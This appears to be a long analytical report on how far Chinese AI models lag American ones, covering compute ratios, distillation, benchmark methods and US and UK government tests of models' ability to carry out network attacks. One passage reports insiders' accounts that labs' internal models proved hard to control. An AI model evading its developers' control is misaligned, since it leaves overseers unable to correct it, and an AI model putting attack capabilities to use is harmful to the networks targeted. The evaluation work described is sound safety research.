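The formula assumes that followers learn new methods at once. If they learn them d years late, and methods improve by a factor A each year, the effective handicap becomes k·Aᵈ. If methods improve threefold a year, a year of perfect secrecy turns a tenfold deficit into a thirtyfold one, and the 11-month lag in the worked example becomes 16 months. With six months of secrecy, the lag is about 14 months. If methods never spread, and the follower makes its own discoveries more slowly than the leader, the lag grows indefinitely.

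Even immediate disclosure may not help everyone equally. In experiments Ho describes, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs thirty times larger. A follower that trains at a smaller scale gains less from such a method, so growth figures measured at the frontier overstate its prospects.

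The lag also grows if k does. Suppose the leader's compute grows fourfold a year and the follower's 2.5-fold, and both gain threefold a year from better methods. A tenfold compute deficit then becomes 26-fold in two years, and the lag grows from 11 months to almost 16. These growth rates are plausible. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, while quarterly worldwide sales of AI chips, measured in computing power, are growing 2.5-fold a year. Leading developers can outgrow the market because, by Epoch AI's estimate, most AI compute still goes to other uses. Once they use most of the chips, though, they can grow only as fast as the chip supply, and the world already spends close to $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure.

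### Whether compute or technique puts a developer ahead

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the effect of compute from that of technique. They collected training compute and scores for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The scores came from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects. The regression was

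logit(score) = β₀ + β·log₁₀(compute) + period effect + company effect + remainder.

The logit is the natural logarithm of score/(1 − score), and using it keeps predicted scores between 0 and 100%. The period effect represents progress that all developers share, the company effect represents proprietary technique, and the remainder represents anything specific to one model. The estimate of β was 0.79, so ten times the compute would raise a model's score from 50% to about 69%.

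Across all 809 models, compute explained 32% of the variation in scores, company effects about 14% and shared progress roughly 7%. Almost half was unexplained by these three factors. Shared progress multiplied effective compute by 7.5 between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024. Oddly, the effect for the last period is no larger than for the middle one, so the regression shows no shared progress during 2024.

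Compute mattered much more at the top. The best score rose from 30% for Meta's Llama 2 70B to 85% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a gain of 2.5 on the logit scale, while training compute rose by a factor of about 5,000. Compute contributed 2.9 to that gain, shared progress 0.7 and company technique 0.3, while GPT-4.5's inefficiency relative to other OpenAI models subtracted 1.3. This breakdown is the basis for the paper's headline figure that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier.

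The factor of 5,000 is doubtful because OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute, and the study relies on an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ operations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says only that the largest runs have likely exceeded 10²⁶. If the true figure were 2 × 10²⁶, compute would have contributed about 1.9 of the 2.5, which is still by far the largest contribution. Mertens and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they excluded every model whose estimate came from that source.

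A more serious limitation is that this comparison describes how the frontier moved over two years much better than it describes who leads on a given day. Growth in compute outweighed everything else over those two years, but two rivals training models in the same month may differ in compute by a factor of ten, and differences in technique can be that large. The study estimates that Microsoft used compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers did, and DeepSeek 2.3 times. The estimate for OpenAI, the company at the frontier, is about ten times, but its standard error is almost as large, so the data can't settle whether OpenAI had a secret technique.

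Technique mattered most for models below the frontier. Among major developers, the compute needed to score 15% fell fiftyfold, with companies' own techniques and shared progress contributing about equally. When small developers are included, it fell by a factor of nearly 8,000.

Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without superior access to compute. They add that techniques may spread more slowly than people often assume, because part of the gain in efficiency is proprietary. This second conclusion needs some care because their company effect includes the use of stronger "teacher" models, so a firm that learned from a rival's model would appear to have proprietary techniques of its own. The study also leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Several companies reproduced these models within months of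 OpenAI's first one.

### Three ways to offset a tenfold deficit

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), also by Ho, examines whether a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute can make up the difference. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI took Anthropic's figure from press reports based partly on the company's projections, and the others from financial documents that MiniMax and Zhipu published when they listed their shares in January 2026. Neither Chinese company is among the country's largest technology firms, so the ratio for China as a whole is smaller. Ho considers three ways to catch up and points out that each works only if it helps the developer with less compute more than it helps the leader.

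One route for a follower is to invent better methods than the leader. Scarcity pushes researchers to economise, and DeepSeek found several widely admired efficiencies. But testing whether an idea works at scale takes compute, and richer companies pay more for talent. A junior researcher earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek. Ho also notes that Google and OpenAI developed modern language models and reasoning models, though this is weaker evidence because early success also helped to make those companies rich. The formula supports his conclusion more strongly. A follower could cancel a tenfold deficit by invention alone only if its methods were about two years ahead of the leader's, assuming methods improve threefold a year, or one year ahead if they improve tenfold.

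A follower can also catch up by copying the leader's methods, and there is good evidence that this is fast. Within seven months of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, a small academic team had built a system that scored 80% on an accuracy measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek's first major reasoning model, R1, used about a tenth of the training compute of OpenAI's o1, though the o1 figure is a guess.

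Ho still doubts that copying closes the gap. Leaders copy followers too, especially those that publish their models. Using a copied method also requires a new training run, which might take three months, and the leader keeps advancing in that time. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, which they would be unlikely to do if they could simply adopt finished methods. The lag formula already assumes perfect and instant copying, which keeps a follower from falling further back, but at the central growth rates a follower with a tenfold deficit still trails by 7 to 12 months.

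Distillation is the route Ho takes most seriously, because it clearly favours the developer with the weaker model. DeepSeek used R1, which scored 72% on a test of graduate-level science, to train smaller models. One with 32 billion parameters scored 62%, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 34%. Olmo 3, an open model trained with distillation and other techniques, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training text. Ho infers that distillation can cut the compute needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold. The worked example above, which cuts the handicap from 10 to 3.3, is consistent with this.

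Distillation can shorten the lag only so far, because a follower cannot learn from a model until it has access to that model. If the leader kept each new model to itself for three months and the follower then needed three months to collect outputs and train, the lag behind the leader's best internal model could not fall below six months, whatever the values of k and G. Comparisons of public models would show a smaller lag because they leave out the leader's unreleased models.

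Ho concludes that a tenfold deficit is probably too large to overcome, though a breakthrough as large as reasoning models could change that. He guesses, with low confidence, that the compute gap between American and Chinese developers had not changed much up to April 2026, which would explain why the lag had not changed much either. He expects it to widen or hold over the next two or three years. Tang Jie of Zhipu has said it may already be widening.

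### When AI speeds up AI research

If AI systems do more of the research, the leader has the advantage of the most capable systems and the most chips to run them on. There are signs that AI has begun to take on more of this work. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, contributors to OpenAI's Codex software completed very demanding pieces of code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) calls such evidence suggestive and the evidence for a runaway process limited.

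Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when recursive self-improvement would sustain itself. Better methods make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better methods, but the problems that remain after each discovery tend to be harder. Whether progress accelerates depends on an elasticity, ε, the percentage by which the rate of discovery rises when methods become 1% more efficient, counting both the direct effect and the effect through more capable AI. If ε is above 1, progress accelerates without extra people or chips.

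The same threshold determines whether a lead widens. The proportional growth rate of methods varies with their level raised to the power ε − 1. If ε is below 1, a follower with equal resources improves faster than the leader because it still has easier discoveries to make, and the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's shrinks. If ε is above 1, the leader improves faster and the ratio grows.

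Cunningham and colleagues estimate that reaching the threshold requires AI research productivity to rise by 15% for each point that models gain on Epoch's index of capabilities. They estimate that it has risen by roughly 9% per point since coding agents arrived. The feedback is therefore not yet strong enough, although it has been getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues describe both the data and the model as very uncertain.

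Even above the threshold, the lag in months need not grow, because two developers with identical resources follow the same path, one a little later than the other. But as progress accelerates, the same lag means a larger gap in capability. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a period of rapid progress on an ability scale from 0, where AI automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader takes 18 months to go from 0 to 1 and covers the second half of the scale in the last three. On that path, a follower who stayed exactly six months behind would begin 0.06 below the leader and end 0.71 below, a gap about twelve times as large.

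Gan's follower progresses partly by its own research, at speed a, and partly by absorbing what the leader knows, which closes a fraction δ of the gap every month:

follower's speed = a + δ × gap.

If the leader stops, the follower catches up after (1/δ)·ln(1 + δ × gap/a) months. This is longer than the original lag because the follower has less left to absorb as the gap closes. In Gan's example, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has halted. It gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader and closes 10.6% of the gap each month. With as much compute as the leader, it would need 4.4 months. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The 81% has not been measured and was chosen to make the model fit those two figures.

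If the leader moves at a steady speed v, the gap settles at (v − a)/δ. Dividing by v gives a lag of (1 − a/v)/δ months, which can never exceed 1/δ, or a little over nine months with Gan's value of δ. The lag would stay below this limit however much AI-assisted research sped up the leader, but the gap in ability would grow without limit as the leader's speed increased. A leader that slowed down would still stay ahead as long as its speed was at least a, the speed of the follower's own research.

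### The compute objection

Many researchers doubt that automated research could speed up AI progress that much, because even a huge number of AI researchers would achieve little without chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research compute in 2024 on experiments and 10% on final training runs.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure whether extra research labour can substitute for scarce compute. They found that it can quite easily in their main model, but hardly at all in an alternative that accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments. The data are not enough to tell which model is right. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a theoretical paper, models when AI can replace human researchers but deliberately omits shortages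 of compute for training and experiments.

Ho gives another reason for doubt in *The least understood driver of AI progress*. If much of the past gain in efficiency came from a few methods that work better at larger scale, then progress in methods depended on more compute, and research effort explains less of the gain. He acknowledges that automated researchers might get around this dependence by finding methods that help greatly at large scale, finding many small improvements that work at any scale, or producing better training data. He suspects the first two are hard, since people would otherwise have found such methods already, and leans towards thinking a shortage of compute will hold progress back.

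Chips are one of several constraints on AI progress. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that after full automation even the present pace of efficiency gains would multiply the research workforce a hundredfold, though long training runs could still limit progress. A July 2026 report by Phil Trammell for Epoch AI argues that it would be difficult to divide work among millions of virtual researchers and combine their results.

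If the objection is right and compute holds back research, the leader cannot pull far ahead through software alone, and the lag stays near what the ratio of compute implies. But the follower also cannot use automated researchers to make up for its shortage of chips. If labour can replace compute, a follower with a good enough model could automate its research too, though with a tenth of the leader's chips it could run only about a tenth as many copies.

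The leader's release policy may matter as much as these other factors. When a company sells access to its best model, its competitors' engineers can use it to write code and plan experiments where the terms of service allow. If the leader kept the model for its own researchers, followers would lose that help and could no longer train on the model's outputs. In Gan's equation, δ would then fall and the nine-month limit would rise, so the lead could grow in months as well as in ability.

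## Tests of AI models: how many months the followers are behind

Under the lag formula, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute should trail by 5 to 12 months, or 3 to 6 if it also trains on a stronger model's outputs. Testers can check this by giving American and Chinese models the same problems. Their estimates of the lag in 2026 range from about 5 weeks to 10 months. Estimates for Moonshot's Kimi K3 alone range from 5 weeks to 6 months, so much of the disagreement must come from how testers measure the lag.

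### How to measure a lag

A tester runs the follower's new model on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks) and looks up when the leader first released a model that scored as well. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) calls the time between the two releases the backward-looking gap. The forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. Governments usually want to know the forward-looking gap, but nobody can observe it until the follower reaches that level.

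Companies release models weeks or months apart, and the scores of two models seldom match. A new Chinese model usually scores between two American ones, so the tester has to decide which of them to count from. Counting from the weaker, older model gives a longer lag. Some analysts instead draw a trend line through each country's best models and measure the distance between the lines, which reduces the effect of luck but can hide a real jump in capability.

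Any one benchmark stops being useful once every good model scores close to 100%, so testers combine many of them. The usual tool is item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. Software finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the recorded results, so two models can be placed on the same scale even if they took partly different tests. The method assumes that one number can describe a model. If a model is excellent at mathematics and poor at hacking, its overall score understates its ability in mathematics and overstates its ability in hacking.

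### Epoch AI's index

Epoch AI used an index of this kind to measure how far Chinese models were behind American ones on each day since 2023. It counted back from each day to the last time the best American model scored no more than one point above that day's best Chinese model. The lag averaged 7 months and ranged from 4 to 14. It reached 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4, which was released in March 2023.

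Those data stop in December 2025, when no Chinese model had yet passed o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. In scores Epoch AI published in May 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 passed o3 in January 2026, just over nine months after OpenAI released it. The lag is 13 months if counted from December 2024, when OpenAI announced o3, almost four months before releasing it.

The four-month average lag for open-weight models in 2026 uses a more lenient definition of catching up. Epoch AI recalculated its index many times on random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag rose to six months.

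The capability gap over the same period averaged 8 points. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that pace an 8-point rise takes nearly seven months. OpenAI needed eight and a half months to cover a similar distance, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. Six or seven months therefore seems a fairer estimate of the lag in the first half of 2026 than four. The longer lag also weakens the case that distillation had reduced the followers' disadvantage, because the formula gives a seven-month lag for a full tenfold deficit if methods improve tenfold a year.

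Few other countries have a model worth placing on this scale. The French company Mistral released Mistral Medium 3 in May 2025. It scored about 135, which put it nearly eight months behind the American frontier and slightly below a DeepSeek model from March 2025. The uncertainty range for Mistral's score is wide, from 125 to 136.

### The US government's tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US Department of Commerce, runs Chinese models on its own machines. In late 2025, it tested Kimi K2 Thinking, then the most capable Chinese model (CAISI, 2025). The model scored 89% on a broad test of knowledge, about the same as GPT-5's 90%. On a test of repairing real software, it scored 56%, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released more than five months earlier.

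DeepSeek V4 Pro followed in April 2026. CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind the frontier, at roughly the level of GPT-5. DeepSeek estimated a lag of 3 to 6 months in its own report, even though the model looked about equal to American models only two months old on the benchmarks the company chose.

CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Outsiders cannot see the tasks in two of them. CAISI built PortBench, which asks a model to rewrite a program in another programming language, and has not published it. The ARC Prize Foundation keeps back the version of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, that CAISI used, although a few outside parties may have seen it. Some of the results against Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026:

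| Test | Tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | public | 92% | 97% |
| FrontierScience (science) | public | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | public | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | public | 79% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | public | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | private | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | mostly private | 63% | 46% |

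On CAISI's combined scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5, which came out within a day of DeepSeek V4, scored 1,260. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over DeepSeek V4 means about 14 times the odds. If DeepSeek V4 solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

This result is open to several objections. CAISI gave each of the five fields equal weight, and hacking and abstract reasoning had only one test each. The three tests on which DeepSeek V4 fell furthest behind Opus 4.6 therefore carried half the total weight. With more weight on mathematics and science, the two models would have looked about equal. CAISI also estimated the hacking score from a sample of the tasks, and nobody outside CAISI can check PortBench. CAISI belongs to the department that administers American export controls,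 so it has some stake in how far behind China appears to be.

CAISI's numbers are also hard to combine with other published results. A reader commenting on *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, noted that CAISI reported a score of 63% for Opus 4.6 on ARC-AGI-2, while the official result was about 69%. CAISI averages the scores differently from the makers of ARC-AGI-2.

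CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, which counts against the charge of cherry-picking. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on one science test, so a faulty installation of the model is unlikely. Another tester could reasonably weight the benchmarks differently. But the drop of 14 to 17 points on the three harder tests is large, and those tests matter more than another set of school mathematics problems to anyone who wants to use a model for new work.

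CAISI's next report found a shorter lag, of six months. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) placed the overall ability of GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) released on 16 June 2026, level with that of GPT-5.2, from the previous December. Z.ai had said the model's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would mean a lag of three weeks to two months. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%.

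### One model, five lags

After Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, some American analysts concluded that China had caught up with the United States. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, published a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". He wrote that the model had overturned the accepted view that China was six to eight months behind, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

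Different yardsticks give very different answers for this one model:

| Yardstick for Kimi K3 | Calculated by | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, nearest American models | scaling01 | 1.2–1.6 |
| The same index, distance between trend lines | scaling01 | 2.9 |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index, nearest American model | Raschka | 3.1 |
| Epoch AI's index, nearest American models | scaling01 | 4.4–5.3 |
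| Epoch AI's index, distance between trend lines | scaling01 | 6.1 |

scaling01 argues that the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, measures everyday usefulness better than it measures general ability, because work by AI agents and short programming problems make up 58% of the weighting. Epoch AI's index relies less on hand-picked weights and accounts for each benchmark's difficulty, but its score for Kimi K3 was provisional and came from a handful of benchmarks.

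Moonshot's own results were more flattering. It reported scores on 35 benchmarks, and Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. scaling01 found that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent work, none tested hacking, biology or very long documents, and there was no serious test of mathematics. In Epoch AI's run of FrontierMath, a set of hard unpublished mathematics problems, Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a model then seven months old. But Kimi K3 matched Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently, which is a useful skill for a developer short of chips.

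The same analyst also forecast when Moonshot would match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. He estimated that Mythos Preview would score about 161 on Epoch AI's index, where Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 155.5. He projected from Moonshot's trend that it would reach 161 on 23 December 2026, eight and a half months after Mythos Preview, with a 90% interval starting on 7 November. Moonshot probably got there sooner. It launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, six and a half months after Mythos Preview. That model scores 337 on the Progress Index, well above the 323 of Claude Fable 5, which scores 160 on Epoch AI's index. This is only a rough check on the forecast, because it compares scores across two indexes and Chinese models tend to do better on those from Artificial Analysis.

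Raschka puts Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1, counting to 4 November, when the weights became public. Moonshot had already been offering the model through its own service for 12 days, so the company was only 52 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December. By this measure, the open-weight lag is shorter for China than for the United States.

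A gap expressed as a percentage needs even more care. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 put the best Chinese model 2.7% behind the best American one. The figure compares ratings based on users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. The leaders' ratings are around 1,500, so 2.7% is about 40 points, which means that users prefer the better model's answer roughly 56% of the time. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, so the organisers could add 1,000 to every rating and reduce the gap to 1.6% without any change in the models. Votes on ordinary conversations are also weak evidence of how well models solve hard problems, because few users set such problems and even fewer can judge the answers.

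### Tests of hacking ability

Governments have tested the lag most carefully in hacking, because the developer of a downloadable model can't cut off people who use it to attack networks. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reported that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, down from 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025.

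The institute gave the models 70 separate problems, ranging from beginner to expert level, with five attempts at each. It also tested whether they could carry out a complete attack on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the separate problems, GLM-5.2 was comparable to Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the network, it got as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier.

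DeepSeek V4 was five months behind on the separate problems. On the simulated network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier in hacking even when it was released. DeepSeek V4's lag in long attacks was therefore more than seven months, and the headline range describes only the best open-weight model available. UK AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has few simulated networks and cannot tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or loses track of a long plan.

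Later in July the British and American institutes published a joint test of Kimi K3. One benchmark, ExploitBench, asks a model to turn 41 known flaws in browser software into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, compared with an average of 76.2% for the leading American models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, South China Morning Post). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the American models gained full control of the target in an average of 20 of the 41 cases, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

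The joint assessment gives no lag in months, but older results show that Kimi K3 was more than 12 weeks behind. GPT-5.5, released 12 weeks before Kimi K3, had scored 41% when CAISI ran the same benchmark, a higher score than Kimi K3's. The two sets of scores are not perfectly comparable. GLM-5.2 scored 21% in CAISI's report and 24% in the joint one two weeks later.

On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, while the most capable closed models completed it in six or seven. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company systems without human help once inside the network. The simulated network had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty.

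In December the institute found a much closer match when it compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with better security (UK AISI, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Mythos 5 dates from June 2026 and K3.1 Pro from October, so the lag was between four and five months. The institute judged that the gap had "broadly held" since July. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro completed the attack on the easiest network in three attempts out of ten and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, K3.1 Pro succeeded once, while Mythos 5 came close but never succeeded.

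Ten attempts are too few to rank the models, because a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65% could plausibly produce three successes in ten. Neither model broke into the hardest network, but two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had both done so in tests that the institute reported the week before. The match was therefore with the best models of June, which newer models had since surpassed.

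K3.1 Pro reached this level although Moonshot had tried to make it worse at hacking. The company removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data, which lowered its score on one hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Kimi K3 had scored 33% on that test, so the general improvement from K3 to K3.1 Pro brought most of the hacking ability with it. Moonshot must have trained some version without the filter to get the 90.5% score, so the published model's lag probably overstates how far behind the company is.

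UK AISI and CAISI measured the American models' maximum ability by switching off their outer safeguards, which stay on for paying customers. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. For an attacker without inside access to an American laboratory, the practical difference between the models is therefore smaller than the scores suggest.

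### Why the estimates disagree

Using private rather than public tests changes the estimated lag more than any other choice whose effect has been measured. *How far behind are open models* collected about 110 comparisons from 17 benchmarks. It set score thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and measured how long after the first closed model the first open model crossed each one. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private ones.

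A likely reason is that developers tune their models to public tests, or fail to keep the published answers out of the training data. All companies have some incentive to tune to tests, but a follower with few customers depends more on its scores to attract attention. In *Import AI 465*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) called Kimi K3's scores exceptionally strong and typically equal to or just behind those of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but noticed a brittleness that suggested tuning to benchmarks. Clark works for a competitor, but the British and American test results published three days later support his suspicion.

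Private tests can also exaggerate the lag. Their owners often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions from the developer, and a badly configured host lowers the score. OpenAI has had access to some FrontierMath problems, and the makers of ARC-AGI have to send their puzzles through the American companies' systems to test closed models. Both could raise American scores. Thresholds also favor closed models, because the first model to cross one has usually had a little luck, and testers try more closed models than open ones. Even so, the true lag on unfamiliar work is probably closer to the figure from private tests. The newsletter Interconnects found that open models were very far behind on a few unfamiliar benchmarks and less robust in daily use, but closer overall than many people had expected.

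Test scores also depend on how much effort testers put into getting the best out of a model. This work, called elicitation, includes writing better instructions, supplying tools and allowing more computation. CAISI used a special prompt from Z.ai for its mathematics tests, and GLM-5.2's scores were 5–10% lower without it. UK AISI made no special effort of this kind and thinks its results slightly understate what the open models can do. A government or competent criminal group that seriously wanted to use one of these models would put in that effort.

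A lag measured in months also doesn't reflect price. At the developers' advertised rates, a full attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4. An operator could make about seventy attempts with DeepSeek V4 for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts help only if the weaker model sometimes succeeds, and on average DeepSeek V4 did not get far.

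It is harder to tell whether the lag is shrinking than how long it is. The hacking tests suggest that it narrowed during 2026, and CAISI's overall figure fell from eight months in April to six in June. But Epoch AI found that the average lag for open-weight models had grown to four months, up from three between 2023 and October 2025. The LessWrong analysis also found a growing gap, which was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. Trend lines drawn by scaling01 cross in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never cross on Epoch AI's.

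A single release can move these numbers by months. On Raschka's chart, the lag at release is 71 days for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for K3.1 Pro, with no steady trend over the whole period. Most of the evidence fits a roughly constant lag with a few months of noise. Hacking may be an exception, since the same institute used much the same tests both times and found that the lag clearly fell between 2025 and July 2026. It had not changed further by December.

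### Models the leaders have not released

All of these estimates compare released models. If the leader holds a finished model for some months before release, and the follower does the same for a shorter time, then

true lag = public lag + leader's delay − follower's delay.

Mythos Preview gives an idea of the size of the correction. Anthropic employees had a version of it from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its announcement, though it may not have been the final version. *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, another LessWrong post, compares Kimi K2.6, released in April, with Opus 4.6, a February model that scored slightly lower. That suggests a lag of under two months. A reply objected that Anthropic already had Mythos in February, while Moonshot had probably released its own model within a couple of weeks of finishing it, and put the true lag at about six months.

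The delay may have grown since then. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to control in internal tests. Staff were discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. The report relies on insiders' accounts, and nobody has published test scores that could be used to estimate the lead in months. Moonshot and DeepSeek also have unreleased models, about which even less is known.

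If American companies did stop releasing their best models, the public frontier would stop advancing. Chinese models would reach it within months, and every public estimate of the lag would fall towards zero, even if the American companies were pulling further ahead in private. Something like this may have happened on a small scale in July. scaling01 suspected that Kimi K3 looked so strong partly because OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back finished models while the legal position on releases was uncertain. Fable 5.1 came out just under seven weeks after Kimi K3.

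The lag between public models is still the right measure for a foreign government that can only buy or download what companies release, but it is a minimum for a rival state trying to judge what American laboratories or agencies could do with their best systems.

### What the months mean in ability

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures ability by the length of task a model can complete. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks, mostly in software, that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR found that this horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours for public models. A lag of L months therefore corresponds to a factor of

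2^(L/3.6)

in the length of task.

| Lag (months) | Leader's horizon ÷ follower's | Follower's horizon if the leader's is 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 18 hours |
| 4 | 2.2 | 12 to 13 hours |
| 7 | 3.8 | 7 hours |
| 10 | 6.9 | 4 hours |

With a four-month lag, a model can complete tasks that take a person a day and a half about half the time. With a seven-month lag, it reaches that success rate only on tasks that take one working day. How far a lagging model falls behind depends on the pace at the frontier. If horizons doubled only every seven months, the frontier model's horizon would be 2 times as long as that of a model seven months behind, instead of 3.8 times.

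The conversion assumes that Chinese models are as far behind on METR's tasks as on other tests, but there is little direct evidence on this. In the discussion of *How far behind are open models*, a reader cited METR's finding that Moonshot's K2 model of November 2025 had a horizon of 58 minutes on an older version of the tasks. That was about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released more than eight months earlier, which suggests that the longer lags in the table are more realistic.

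A model with a shorter horizon fails more often at long tasks, but some users can try again. If Kimi K3 completes The Last Ones in one attempt out of ten, and the attempts are independent, ten attempts give it about a 65% chance of at least one success, which is as good as a single attempt by the best American models in the July tests. An attacker facing a network with no defenders could close much of the gap by trying repeatedly. Repetition helps much less against defenders who notice the first failure, or in a research project where nobody can tell a wrong answer from a right one, so the better model keeps its advantage in those cases.

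## Compute records: who holds the chips and what export controls have changed

A state with a weaker model can compensate by making more attempts at a task, but this takes more chips, since ten attempts need about ten times as much computing as one. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage over China in AI compute at nine to one, and Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts it at roughly seven to one. The difference between these estimates hardly affects the time lag. With compute growing fivefold a year and methods improving threefold, the lag formula gives about ten months at nine to one and nine months at seven to one. The difference matters more for how many copies of a model a country can run at once, since that number is proportional to its chips.

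### Counting chips from the outside

Neither government publishes a full count, so researchers work from company accounts, satellite images and press reports. They count different chips in H100-equivalents, based on how many 8-bit calculations each chip can do per second. The H100 is a chip that Nvidia, the leading American designer, began shipping in 2022. Nvidia's newer B200 and B300 each count as about 2.5 H100s, and the Ascend 910C from the Chinese company Huawei counts as about 0.76.

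H100-equivalents measure capacity for training models better than capacity for running them. Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, counts as 0.15 of an H100, yet ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls it arguably the better chip for answering users' requests, because it moves data in and out of memory quickly.

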